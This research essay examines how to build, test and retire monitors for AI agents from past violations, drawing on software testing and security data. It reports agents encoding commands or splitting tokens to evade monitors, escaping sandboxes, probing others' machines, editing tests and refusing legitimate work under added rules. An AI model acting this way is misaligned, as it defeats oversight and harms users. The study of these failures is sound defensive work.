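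Xiao and colleagues tested their household rules on 50 harmless tasks designed to resemble dangerous ones, such as putting a potato, rather than a fork, in the microwave. The rules raised no false alarms, but with only 50 tasks the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. The researchers also found no false alarms on 35 harmless browser tasks, but the agent completed only 8 of those, so many sessions may have ended before they reached a difficult case.

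Dai and Wang's results show why these tests matter. They gave their 15 rules to a coding agent as instructions and ran it on 100 tasks they had not used to write the rules. Each task contained a planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The share of runs with abnormal behavior fell from 69% to 26.7%, but the agent refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of runs, which it had never done without the rules. The share of runs in which it did everything right still rose, from 21.7% to 35%.

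The rules instructed the agent rather than monitoring it, and the reviewers could see which runs had used them. But a monitor that blocks actions could easily cause similar problems. All 15 rules came from failures, which contain little information about when the same action would have been acceptable.

### Writing and refining a rubric

The study of 8,600 coding sessions includes a detailed published procedure for turning examples into a rubric. The researchers first read individual sessions and chose two behaviors to measure, overselling and monitor evasion. For each one, they gave the model Claude Fable a plain description of the behavior, annotated transcripts that contained it, and finished rubrics for unrelated behaviors to show the format. The model drafted a rubric with a definition, a decision procedure, worked examples and an answer format. The researchers then reviewed the draft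 and rewrote parts of it by hand.

The rubric for monitor evasion has five steps. The judge, which is the language model that applies the rubric, does the following:

1. It lists every process meant to check the agent's work, such as a test or a required review.
2. It confirms that the process applied to this piece of work.
3. It looks for an action that weakened or skipped the process.
4. It excludes cases in which the user knowingly approved the bypass.
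5. It confirms the violation and describes how serious it was.

Much of the rubric deals with excuses. If an agent argues that a review was unnecessary, the judge must disregard the argument. A general instruction such as "just get it done" doesn't count as permission to skip a test. The worked examples also include acceptable behavior that resembles a violation, in which an agent makes a failing test pass by fixing the code rather than by deleting the test, which would be a violation.

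The researchers ran the rubrics on 100 random sessions, read some of the cases the judge had marked as severe, and rewrote the rubrics to correct its mistakes. They also compared the results with a small set of sessions they had labeled by hand. After several rounds, they added a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. For every case marked as severe, it wrote the strongest argument that no violation had occurred, then decided whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubrics again.

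This procedure is well suited to removing false alarms, the researchers' main concern, but much less useful for finding violations the judge missed. The skeptic reviewed only cases the judge had already flagged, so it could remove flags but not add them. The random sessions don't help much either. Only about 2% of sessions contained severe evasion, so a sample of 100 would contain about two such cases on average and have a roughly 15% chance of containing none. Estimating the miss rate would require labeling a much larger set of sessions by hand or using a separate collection of known violations.

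The researchers also found some violations harder to judge than others. To catch an agent that claims its work is ready but never ran a required review, the judge has to search the entire transcript to confirm that the review is missing.

### Having a model write the rule after an incident

AIR automates more of the process. It starts with incident rules, each of which names a tool, describes a harmful result and explains how to repair the damage. Whenever the agent uses that tool, AIR has the agent inspect its surroundings and decide whether the harm has occurred. If so, the agent repairs what it can, stops the task and then writes a new guardrail rule based on its plan, the action it took and the result. From then on, AIR compares each new plan with the guardrail rules and blocks any that match.

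In one example, an agent preparing a report on a computer's configuration copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. The incident rule detects the exposed copy, and the agent deletes it. The new guardrail rule blocks plans to copy files from system directories into users' folders. This would prevent a repeat, but it would also block copying the many system files that aren't sensitive.

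Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three agents that used OpenAI's GPT-5: a coding agent, a household robot in a simulator and an agent that operates a web browser. The tasks came from existing safety benchmarks and were designed to lead to harm. The researchers first wrote the incident rules by hand, then repeated the test with rules written by GPT-5. The table gives the share of incidents that AIR detected.

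| Agent | Incidents in the first test | Detected with hand-written rules | Detected with model-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 567 | 96% | 85% |
| Household | 143 | 100% | 96% |
| Browser | 47 | 94% | 89% |

The model-written rules did fairly well, given that nobody corrected them. But GPT-5 had seen examples of risky tasks from the same benchmarks, and the researchers had based their own rules on the benchmarks' descriptions of each risk. Both sets of rules therefore had an advantage that a builder wouldn't have with a new kind of violation.

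A separate experiment tested whether the guardrail rules prevent incidents from recurring. The researchers sampled 100 tasks each for the coding and household agents and 50 for the browser agent, then ran them three times. The first round started with no guardrail rules, and AIR could add or revise them after each incident.

| Agent | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Guardrail rules at the end |
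|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Household | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Browser | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Nine rules were enough to stop the coding agent's 54 incidents, so the rules were not simply copies of individual cases. However, each round used the same tasks, and the rules came from incidents in those tasks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AIR can stop an agent from repeating a known mistake, but much weaker evidence of how the rules would perform on other tasks.

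### Replaying the incident

A builder can replay an incident in two ways. One is to run the monitor on the stored transcript, which directly tests whether it would have flagged the original act. The other is to put an agent back into the original situation with the new safeguards active, which tests the agent and the monitor together.

OpenAI's replay used the second method. It recreated situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more bad actions than before. OpenAI gave three examples of the misses, which it judged to be low in severity:

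- The model started a second coding agent with a setting called `--yolo`, which it didn't need for the task.
- It noticed that a computing resource was missing and began exploring other machines without a good reason. It also tried, unsuccessfully, to reach some that belonged to other employees.
- It tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out.

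The last example seems minor mainly because the command failed. If a monitor misses the same command next time, the damage might be much greater, so it would be useful to grade misses by what the agent attempted as well as by what happened.

OpenAI did not publish how many situations it replayed or what share of bad actions the safeguards caught. It notes that the model doesn't necessarily repeat the same action in a replay, partly because its behavior is random and partly because the recreated environment is imperfect. If the model behaves well, the monitor has nothing to catch. The situations also came from the incidents that had shaped the safeguards, so the replay mainly tested whether OpenAI had fixed problems it already knew about.

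A replay is easier to interpret when it is also run without the new safeguard. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five old failures on Claude Sonnet 5.5, each three times with its fix and three times without. In one, an agent had added a feature but left outdated counts elsewhere in the documentation. The mistake returned in all three runs without the fix and in neither of the two runs the agent completed with it. This suggests that the fix worked, although the sample is tiny. In three other cases, the failure never occurred, even without the fix. If he had tested only with the fixes, all four would have looked like successes.

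In the fifth case, a small flaw spoiled the replay. The stored project contained a list of deadlines, but the agent read the current date from the computer's clock. The deadlines seemed urgent, so the agent followed a rule about avoiding distractions and declined the task in all six runs.

After its break-ins, Anthropic ran its monitors on the stored transcripts and found that auto mode's reviewer would have blocked two of the three main incidents. It also built simulated versions of the situations to test newer models. In one simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better or worse in a real one.

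The best test of a monitor uses violations that played no part in building it. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes an earlier OpenAI monitor that read employees' coding sessions after they ended and sent suspicious ones to human reviewers. Employees' independent reports provided such a test, and the monitor flagged everything they had reported. This is encouraging, but the reports covered only violations that employees had noticed.

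### Deploying the check

OpenAI restored limited access after the replay. It made the first version of its safeguards cautious, then tuned them to interrupt users less often. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around them. When it released a later model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced it was deploying misalignment monitoring broadly.

Even when a monitor correctly flags violations, it can fail if people don't act on the flags. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find training tasks that reward cheating. In some cases, human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A builder who counts every dismissed flag as a false alarm would make this problem worse, because the next version of the monitor would learn to ignore real violations.

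It also helps to keep the incidents, tests and safeguards for each problem together. Stanley proposes a "pattern card", a reusable description of one kind of failure. A card contains several real examples, a suspected cause, instructions for judging whether the failure has occurred, and templates for generating new test cases. It lists the systems to test and the safeguards meant to stop the failure. For the pull request, a card might describe agents that follow a website's instructions over the user's, with the contest as one example. Another team could then use the card to test an agent that handles email and doesn't use GitHub. Stanley gives no results, but the cards would keep teams from separately discovering the same problem, which is a common waste of effort.

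### Retiring the check

Each pattern card has a status of draft, active or retired. Retirement is easy to neglect because nothing prompts it the way an incident prompts someone to add a check. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's project, the written rules for agents grew from about 4,900 words to 17,400 in 18 days. He cut them to 11,900 by hand, but three weeks later they had grown back to 15,100.

He recommends recording which model made each rule necessary, setting a date to test it again, and replaying the original task without the rule whenever the model changes. His 30 replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Three runs are far too few to justify removing an important check, because a failure that doesn't occur in three runs could still have a true rate as high as 63%. It takes about 300 runs without a failure to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%. That would cost about $35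 at his prices, but far more for a model that works for hours on each task.

An obsolete check in a monitor keeps producing false alarms, though it doesn't distract the agent as an obsolete instruction would. If agents stop committing the violation altogether, every flag is a false alarm. That is a good reason to retire the check if the violation is minor. But when the violation is serious, such as uploading a malicious package, a check that almost never finds anything may be worth keeping if it raises few enough false alarms that people keep reading them.

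## How often do new violations repeat old ones?

A check built from an old violation is useful only if something similar happens again. How often that happens determines a monitor's coverage of future violations. A builder can estimate an upper limit on coverage by counting the kinds of violation that appear only once in the archive.

### The Good–Turing estimate

If an archive has 40 incidents and 10 kinds of violation occur in it only once, the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 25%. The estimate comes from picking one of the 40 at random and treating it as though it had just arrived. It would look new only if no other incident in the archive was of the same kind, which is true of 10 of the 40.

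Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this method while breaking German codes in the Second World War. If an archive contains $n$ incidents, and $f_1$ kinds occur exactly once, then

$$\text{chance that the next incident is of a new kind} \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Ecologists use the same formula to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch belongs to a species not yet in their sample. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs.

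In the example, a builder can expect about one in four incidents to be a new kind of violation. The monitor would cover at most 75% of incidents, and only if it had a working check for every kind in the archive.

The estimate is imprecise for small archives. Böhme cites a proof that its mean squared error is below $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of incidents, so the typical error (the square root) is up to 16 percentage points for 40 incidents and 3 points for 1,000. In the example, the true chance could easily be 10% or 40%. The formula also gives every incident equal weight, so a builder can't use it to judge whether the unseen kinds are trivial or disastrous.

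### What counts as a kind

The answer depends heavily on how finely the builder divides violations into kinds. The invented figures below show how the same 40 incidents can lead to very different estimates.

| Division | Example of one kind | Kinds that occur once | Chance that the next incident is of a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | An unauthorized action on an outside website | 2 | 5% |
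| Moderate | Publishing something outside the channel the user named | 10 | 25% |
| Fine | Opening a pull request in a public contest | 30 | 75% |

Sorting violations into broad kinds can make a monitor's coverage look better than it is. OpenAI's pull request and the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police were both unauthorized actions on outside websites. A check that compares an agent's posts with the channel its user named would catch the pull request but miss the tip, because nobody had named a channel. When estimating coverage, violations should therefore count as the same kind only if a single check can catch them all.

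The share of one-off violations also depends on how a builder defines an incident. Suppose one of the 10 one-off violations had happened in nine separate test runs. A builder who counts runs instead of episodes would find 9 one-offs among 48 incidents, or 19%, although the agents behaved no differently. Selecting which cases to publish can raise the share. METR listed only the most interesting cases of cheating from its own tests, which probably makes one-off kinds more common in its list than among all the violations it found.

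### What the estimate assumes

The formula works only if the next incident comes from the same source as the archive. In particular, the relative frequency of each kind of violation must stay roughly constant.

In one of Böhme's experiments, a fuzzer had run 70.5% of the statements in an image-processing library after ten minutes. A related formula, which uses the number of statements that only one input has reached, predicted 71.7% after another five minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. The prediction was too low because this fuzzer reuses inputs that have led to something new, so its discoveries had changed what it tried next. Most of the other predictions in the experiment were within one percentage point.

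AI developers change the source of violations whenever they release a new model or give agents new tools. OpenAI's long-running model broke out of a sandbox that had stopped earlier models, so an estimate of how often new kinds of violation appear could easily have been too low if it was based on those earlier models. One precaution is to recalculate the estimate after each release using only later incidents, though there will be few of them at first. A rise in the rate of new kinds is also a useful warning that the source has changed, because the rate should otherwise fall as the archive grows.

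The estimate also covers only violations that the detection method can find. Böhme compares this to a net that can't catch species smaller than its mesh. From an archive of user complaints, for example, a builder can estimate only how often *users* will notice a new kind of violation.

### Estimating what nobody found

Capture–recapture addresses that limit by comparing two methods of detection. Suppose a monitor finds 60 real violations and human reviewers separately find 30, of which 20 are among the monitor's 60. The monitor found two thirds of the reviewers' violations, so it probably found about two thirds of all violations, which puts the total at about 90. Together they found 70 different violations, so about 20 were missed by both.

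In general, if the two methods find $n_1$ and $n_2$ violations and share $m$ of them,

$$\text{total} \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Biologists use this formula to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. It assumes that the two methods are independent, meaning that the second method is no more likely to find a violation the first one found than one it missed.

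The OpenAI monitor that flagged everything employees had reported shows how much depends on that assumption. According to the company's March 2026 account, the monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI's most powerful model at the time, to review 99.9% of internal coding traffic, including the agents' reasoning. The system sent more severe cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. It also found violations that employees hadn't reported.

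In this case $m$ equals $n_2$, because the monitor found every violation that employees reported. The formula reduces to $n_1$, the number the monitor found, so the estimated number of missed violations is zero, whether employees reported five violations or five hundred.

That estimate is unreliable because employees and the monitor probably both find obvious violations easiest. Suppose there are 100 violations, half obvious and half subtle. The monitor catches all 50 obvious ones and 10 subtle ones, while employees notice 20 obvious ones and no subtle ones. The formula gives $60 \times 20 / 20 = 60$, which leaves out the 40 subtle violations that the monitor missed.

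The result would also be less impressive if employees had reported only a few violations. With five reports, for example, a monitor that missed 45% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of catching all five.

OpenAI also runs other monitors, including older models, over the same sessions. Comparing their flags would give another estimate, but two language models that read the same transcript may well miss the same disguised command, which would make the estimate too low. The formula will give too high a total if one method mainly finds deleted files and the other mainly finds network attacks, because they will share few cases.

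The best way to make the methods independent is to have people closely read a random sample of sessions, because the sample won't be biased toward violations that the monitor easily detects. Reviewers can still miss subtle cases, and they have to read many sessions. If one session in 1,000 contained a violation, they would have to read about 30,000 to find 30 violations.

### Repeated flaws in computer security

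Records of AI violations cover only a few years and many changes of model, while computer security has longer records. Since 2014, Google has tracked zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker releases a fix. Maddie Stone, who wrote several of the company's reviews, checked how many zero-days were variants of previously reported flaws. The table combines her figures from *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021), Stone (2022) and *The ups and downs of 0-days* (Stone, 2023).

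| Period | Zero-days detected | Variants of known flaws | Variants of flaws that attackers had already exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 (25%) | 2 (8%) |
| First half of 2022 | 18 | At least 9 (50%) | At least 4 (22%) |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 (41%) | Over 20% |

The last column is the closest match to an archive of real violations. Its figures are much lower than those in the column before it because many of the known flaws had been reported by researchers and never used in a known attack. Studying only real attacks would have given a defender a head start on about a fifth of the zero-days in 2022. Adding researchers' reports would have raised that to about two fifths.

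The share of violations that count as repeats also depends on how broadly the reviewer defines each kind. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, Stone (2022) judged that only 2 of that year's 58 zero-days were novel. The other 56 used familiar techniques against familiar targets, which is a much looser standard than being a variant of a particular flaw. More broadly still, 39 of the 58 involved memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't.

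Some of the variants were very close to the originals. Between 2018 and 2020, one attacker exploited four similar flaws in Internet Explorer's old scripting engine. In each, the browser failed to track a variable that was still in use and freed its memory. The attacker had to change only a few lines of code to switch from one flaw to another. Microsoft's fix for the second flaw didn't stop the attack that had prompted it. Another flaw, in a Windows printing component, was exploited in 2019, and its 2020 variant differed mainly in the number that identified a type of message.

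These repeats often succeeded because the earlier fix was too narrow. Stone describes fixes that blocked the route a sample attack had taken but left the underlying flaw reachable by another route. ZDI, a program that researches software vulnerabilities, found a similar, more recent case. In November 2023 Microsoft fixed a way around SmartScreen, a Windows feature that warns about untrusted files, and by December a group of attackers was using a new one. An AI monitor that blocked only pull requests to the NanoGPT contest would be too narrow in the same way.

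Google's figures cover only attacks that somebody detected and disclosed, and nobody knows how similar the undetected ones were. The count of known attacks can also change considerably. The first review of 2021 counted 58 zero-days, but *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) gives 106 for 2021. The finding that only two were novel therefore covers little more than half of the later total.

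Successful defenses also change what attackers do next. Stone and Sadowski report that some once-common flaws have almost disappeared and that attackers have moved to components shared by many products. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, found that browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 90 zero-days in 2025, a historic low. The browser sandbox escapes they examined all exploited the underlying operating system or hardware, not a general weakness in the sandbox. The share of repeats in 2022 is therefore a poor guide to the share a few years later.

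### Old rules against new attacks

A new attack can resemble an old one without triggering the old rule, so testing the rules directly is more informative. *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks* (Holm, 2014) tested Snort, a program that compares network traffic with written rules and raises an alert when they match. Holm ran 356 severe attacks against Snort with an old official rule set. The rule writers could have known about 173 of the attacks, and the other 183 were new to the rule set.

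Snort detected 54% of the known attacks and 17% of the new ones, so programs of this kind can detect some new attacks, contrary to a common claim. Some of the new attacks involved commands or files already known to be sensitive, and others contained a telltale run of instructions that do nothing. Holm lowered his estimate for new attacks to a conservative 8.2% after considering how prone the successful rules were to false alarms and how easily an attacker could evade them.

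Snort's rule writers had noticed the same effect. In *Zero day attack protection*, a message to a Snort mailing list, Esler (2013) wrote that analysts at his company, Sourcefire, found "quite often" that an existing rule already covered a vulnerability. He gave no figures, and Sourcefire had an interest in the rules' reputation, but his account makes Holm's result more plausible.

The 54% matters just as much to someone building a monitor, because it means Snort missed almost half of the attacks that its rules' authors could have prepared for. High coverage therefore doesn't guarantee a low miss rate. In the invented archive, where 75% of new violations would belong to known kinds, checks that caught 54% of those would catch about 40% of all new violations, plus any they happened to catch among the new kinds.

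### How AI agents differ from attackers

Attackers look for whatever a defense fails to cover. In most known AI violations, the agent is instead trying to finish its task. In its March account, OpenAI reported no evidence that its coding agents had motivations beyond the task, such as self-preservation. Such an agent has little reason to search for violations that a monitor can't detect, so old checks might work better against it than Snort's rules did against attackers.

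Copies of the same model also tend to repeat each other's mistakes. In Anthropic's resampling experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 acted against the same real company in most continuations. A check written after the first such case could catch many later ones, at least while people keep using that model for similar work.

On the other hand, an agent that meets an obstacle may look for a way around it, as OpenAI's agent did when it split up an authentication token. A monitor that blocks actions can therefore cause new kinds of violation even if the agent never intended to evade it. AI models also change faster than most software, and developers often replace a model within months. The Internet Explorer attacks remained possible for years partly because Windows computers still had the old scripting engine turned on.

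These differences point in opposite directions, and there isn't enough evidence to say which matters more, so it would be unwise to use Google's 41% or Holm's 17% as a forecast for AI agents.

### What recurs among AI violations

The same broad kinds of violation recur across companies. Agents from Anthropic and OpenAI have broken into outside systems during tests, and both companies have caught agents working around restrictions. Users also often report destructive actions by agents. Checks for these kinds of violation will probably remain useful for some time.

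Violations also appear to recur across models from one company. METR's cases from Anthropic's reports include 13 involving Claude Mythos Preview, 7 involving Claude Opus 4.7 and 1 involving Claude Opus 4.6. All three models went against users' intentions, but METR grades its cases by severity and doesn't count them by kind. Someone would have to sort them by kind before applying the Good–Turing formula, and the result would still depend on which incidents Anthropic described in enough detail for METR to include.

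In 2026, OpenAI saw new violations that broadly resembled earlier ones. The March account included agents that encoded commands to get past monitors and agents that tried to upload files to the public internet. By July, an agent had disguised its token and the long-running model had posted its results publicly. Despite the earlier upload attempts, OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed the long-running model's behavior.

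Other violations would have been hard to predict from any archive. In one of OpenAI's March examples, an automated process asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began writing prompt injections in its replies, including an instruction to delete a folder of access keys. OpenAI thought this was more likely to be extreme confusion than a serious attack. The Philadelphia tip was also unexpected, as was "calculator hacking", in which an OpenAI model used its web browser as a calculator.

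These examples don't show how often violations repeat, because people are more likely to publicize a strange violation than a familiar one. A company with complete logs could get a better answer by copying Holm's design. It would run its monitor, as it stood on some past date, on violations that people found after that date without the monitor's help. If the company reported results separately for kinds of violation that were already in the archive and kinds that weren't, it would learn how often violations repeat and how often the old checks catch them.

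## What has regression testing shown about checks built from old failures?

Software companies have kept tests from old failures for decades, and many record the result of every run. Those records show how often such tests find a fault and how often they fail when there is none. Studies of automatic repair and of cloud outages add evidence on two related risks: fixes that only satisfy the tests and alerts that are too narrow.

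### A test for every failure

In *Seven Principles of Software Testing* (2008), Meyer states as a rule that every failed execution must produce a test, which stays in the project's test suite permanently, because corrected faults tend to come back. A programmer might restore an old version of a file, or simplify a strange-looking line of code without knowing it was there to prevent a failure.

Suppose a program that finds the middle of three numbers gives the wrong answer for 5, 5 and 2. The programmer fixes it and adds a test that runs the program on those numbers and checks that the answer is 5. If a later change brings the fault back, the test will fail and the programmer can fix the problem before users see it.

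The test guarantees very little beyond that case. The program might still get 2, 5 and 5 wrong. Meyer quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. He adds that even a million tests can't replace a specification, because each test is a single instance and a specification states the general rule. Software can generate tests from a specification, but working out a specification from tests requires a person. AI incidents have the same limitation. OpenAI's archive contained a pull request on GitHub, and someone still had to work out that the rule was about the channel the user had named.

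### How many tests ever find a fault?

Most tests in a large suite find nothing for long periods. Memon, Gao and colleagues studied this at Google in *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (2017). Google's automated system ran tests about 150 million times on an average day. They examined one month of results from early 2016, covering more than 500,000 code changes and 5.6 million test targets, each of which was a single test or a group of tests that run together.

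| What happened during the month | Test targets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed at least once and never failed | 5,082,803 | 91.4% |
| Neither passed nor failed, probably because the system skipped it | 349,025 | 6.3% |
| Failed at least once and never passed | 15,893 | 0.3% |
| Passed and failed, but gave unreliable results | 46,694 | 0.8% |
| Passed and failed because a change broke or fixed something | 68,466 | 1.2% |

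The other 99% may still have been useful. The data only include tests that Google ran after a programmer had submitted a change, so they leave out any fault that programmers caught by testing beforehand. They also cover only one month. If every target had a 1.2% chance of finding a fault each month, about half would find one within five years. In practice the chances are far from equal, because frequently changed code is more likely to break.

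The study also doesn't separate tests that programmers wrote after a bug from those they wrote along with new code. Tests for old bugs might find more bugs than the average test because they cover code that has failed before, or they might find fewer because programmers are now careful with that code.

Memon and colleagues looked for a way to run tests more selectively rather than deleting any. They mapped how code depends on other code and found that tests more than ten steps away from a change rarely revealed a problem. In a simulation, running only the tests within ten steps used 42% less computing and missed no breakages. An AI monitor can save work in a similar way by checking for unpermitted publishing only when something leaves the agent's sandbox.

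### Failures that reveal no fault

A test can also fail when nothing is wrong with the program. Flaky tests pass on some runs and fail on others with the same code, perhaps because a server responded slowly. Obsolete tests fail because programmers deliberately changed the behavior the tests check.

Flaky tests caused 84% of the changes from pass to fail in a month of test results that Google analyzed. Relatively few targets were flaky, but a flaky target can switch between passing and failing many times. Google reports on its testing blog that its engineers worked hard to fix flaky tests, but new flakiness appeared about as fast as they removed it.

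In *Measuring the Cost of Regression Testing in Practice*, Labuschagne, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2017) looked at both kinds of false alarm in 61 open-source Java projects. These projects used Travis CI, an online service that builds a program and runs its tests whenever a programmer submits a change. The researchers chose failures that lasted exactly one build, so they could see what programmers had changed to make the tests pass again. They then reran each failing build three times.

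The researchers could rerun 935 failures and classified 120 of them (12.8%) as flaky because their results were inconsistent. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers counted a build as reliable if it had originally failed but then passed all three reruns, and flakiness is an obvious explanation for that pattern.

For the other 815 failures, programmers changed only the program in 58.7% of cases, only the tests in 19.3%, and both in 22.0%. Labuschagne and colleagues conclude that 74% of these failures revealed a real defect and that 26% came from a faulty or obsolete test. To get those figures, they assigned 70% of the mixed cases to real defects because about 70% of the changed lines were in the program. Without that assumption, the share of real defects could be between 59% and 81%.

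If the flaky failures are included, between 51% and 70% of all failures revealed a real defect. This corresponds to a monitor's precision, and is high enough to give programmers good reason to investigate each failure. However, the researchers excluded the 20% of projects with the most failures, some of which had left their tests broken for long stretches, so precision may be lower in projects like those.

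One of the faulty tests shows how a check can depend on an irrelevant detail. It deleted a user by email address, but gave the address in capitals when the database stored it in lower case. The test passed on the database system MySQL, which ignores capitalization by default, and failed on Postgres, which doesn't. An AI monitor that looks for a tool by its exact name could similarly fail if developers rename the tool.

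Maintaining tests also takes work. Test code grew from 10.8% to 21.9% of all code in the 61 projects during the study. In nine projects, tests that failed had, on average, needed repair more often than they had found bugs.

### The pesticide paradox

A fixed set of tests finds fewer bugs over time. Boris Beizer called this the pesticide paradox in his 1990 textbook *Software Testing Techniques*, in a passage that textarcana (2011) posted as *Boris Beizer on why test suites wear out*. He argues that every method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs" that the method can't catch.

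Tests find fewer faults over time partly because programmers fix the faults that the tests detect. Suppose a program has 50 faults and its tests can detect 30 of them. Once programmers fix those 30, the tests find nothing, although 20 faults remain. The tests are as good as before, but a clean result is now poor evidence that the program works.

Beizer also thought that programmers who learn what bugs they have been making try to avoid them, so their new bugs are increasingly different from the old ones. Better feedback therefore makes tests lose their effectiveness faster. Beizer regarded this as progress, but warned that a company's most thoroughly tested release yet could fail worse than any before it. He recommended keeping statistics on bugs by kind, so that a team can tell when its tests no longer match the bugs it is getting. The passage contains no measurements, so it doesn't show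 how quickly tests lose their effectiveness.

AI developers should expect something similar when they use evaluations built from past violations to improve a model, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. Passing all of them is good evidence about how the new model handles the violations they cover. But developers selected the model partly because it passed, so the result is much weaker evidence about violations the evaluations don't cover.

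### Is a test that never fails still useful?

A test that has passed for years may be preventing an old fault from returning, or it may be guarding against a mistake nobody would repeat, and the official record can look the same in both cases. If a programmer reintroduces an old fault, sees the test fail on their own computer and fixes it before submitting the code, Travis CI never records the failure. Labuschagne and colleagues suspected this was why some projects almost never failed, and excluded the 20% of projects with the fewest failures.

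Engineers could tell the two apart with more data. Logs of the tests programmers run on their own computers would show which relapses those tests caught early. Engineers could also put the old fault back into a copy of the program, as in mutation testing, and see whether the test still detects it. This wouldn't show whether anyone is likely to bring the fault back. To find that out, a company could keep running all its old tests but hide the results of a random half from programmers. If the faults covered by the hidden tests came back and stayed more often, the visible tests were preventing relapses.

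This is easier with AI agents, because developers can replay a situation without the safeguard. When Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed his five old failures without the fixes, three didn't return. A monitor check that only records flags is even easier to interpret, because it doesn't affect what the agent does in that session. If such a check flags nothing for a long time, either the violation has become rare or the check is missing it.

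Whether to keep running a test also depends on costs. Labuschagne and colleagues describe THEO, a tool built for Microsoft projects that compares the expected cost of running a test with the expected cost of skipping it. In simplified form, a test is worth running when

$$c + fh < dL$$

Here $c$ is the cost of running the test, $f$ the chance of a false alarm, $h$ the cost of investigating one, $d$ the chance that the test catches a real fault and $L$ the loss if that fault gets through. On past data from Microsoft, THEO could skip 35% to 50% of tests while letting 0.2% to 13% of defects escape.

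A large $L$ can justify a check that has never found anything, but THEO can't estimate $d$ well for such a check. It bases the estimate on how often a test has found faults in the past, and a test that has never failed gives almost no information about whether $d$ is one in a thousand or one in a million.

### Passing the tests without fixing the problem

A repair can pass every recorded test and still be wrong. Smith, Barr and colleagues tested two automatic program repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease* (2015). The tools try many small changes, such as deleting a piece of code or copying one from elsewhere in the program, until a version passes all the tests they were given.

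The researchers used faulty programs that students had submitted in an introductory programming class. The programs came from six short assignments, such as finding the middle of three numbers. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one set from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers generated the other from a correct solution, mostly automatically. They gave the tools only the instructor's tests and used the other set to judge the repairs.

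GenProg found at least one repair for 60% of the programs and TrpAutoRepair for 57%. With both tools, the median repair passed all the tests the tool had used but only 75% of the held-out tests. When a program already passed most of the instructor's tests, the tools were more likely to break something than to fix it.

Repairs were better when the tools had more tests, and much better when they used the instructor's tests rather than the generated ones. This suggests that it helps to write tests from the program's purpose rather than from the details of one solution, although each comparison used a different set of held-out tests.

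The students' own repairs also overfitted, and neither tool did significantly better than the students. The students had never seen the instructor's tests. They could only submit a program, learn how many tests it passed and try again. Keeping evaluations secret may therefore not prevent overfitting if developers can keep adjusting a model until its score is perfect.

The 75% figure is a poor guide to how modern AI coding agents perform. The correct solutions to these assignments were only 13 to 24 lines long, and the repair tools had no understanding of what the program was for. A coding agent can read the bug report and work out the purpose, which should help. But it may be able to edit the tests, which GenProg couldn't do, and users have reported agents doing this.

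Someone building a monitor can overfit in the same way by revising a check until it catches every case in the archive. This is another reason to test the check on incidents that weren't used to build it.

### Alerts written after outages

Cloud companies use automated monitors that alert engineers to signs of trouble in live services, such as a surge in errors. When the monitors miss an outage, engineers often write a new alert. This is the closest parallel in software to building an AI behavior monitor from past violations, because the alert checks real use instead of testing a program before release.

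In *How to Fight Production Incidents*, Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues (2022) studied severe incidents in a large Microsoft service. Satarin (2023), in slides with the same title, summarizes their results for 152 incidents in Microsoft Teams, a messaging and meeting service.

| Did monitoring detect the incident properly? | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Yes | 52.0% |
| Unclear | 11.8% |
| No, the monitor had a bug | 10.5% |
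| No, there was no monitor | 8.6% |
| No, the service didn't record the necessary data | 8.6% |
| No, monitoring could not detect this kind of problem | 4.6% |
| No, because of an external effect | 4.0% |

More incidents went undetected because of a faulty monitor than because nobody had written one. Better monitoring was the main lesson in 15.8% of incidents, and better testing in 9.9%. The study left out about 35% of incidents because they had no complete postmortem (a written review of what went wrong), so the shares might differ for incidents that engineers examined less carefully.

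Better testing is sometimes a better remedy than new alerts. About 70% of the incidents with no monitor came from bugs in the code, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend catching such bugs with better tests before release. This finding rests on only about 13 incidents, but Wang, Bansal and colleagues give a plausible reason for it in *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps*: some problems are hard to monitor automatically because a monitor would need information about the whole system's state. Similarly, a monitor that reads one AI agent's transcript can't easily detect harm that depends on what several agents are doing.

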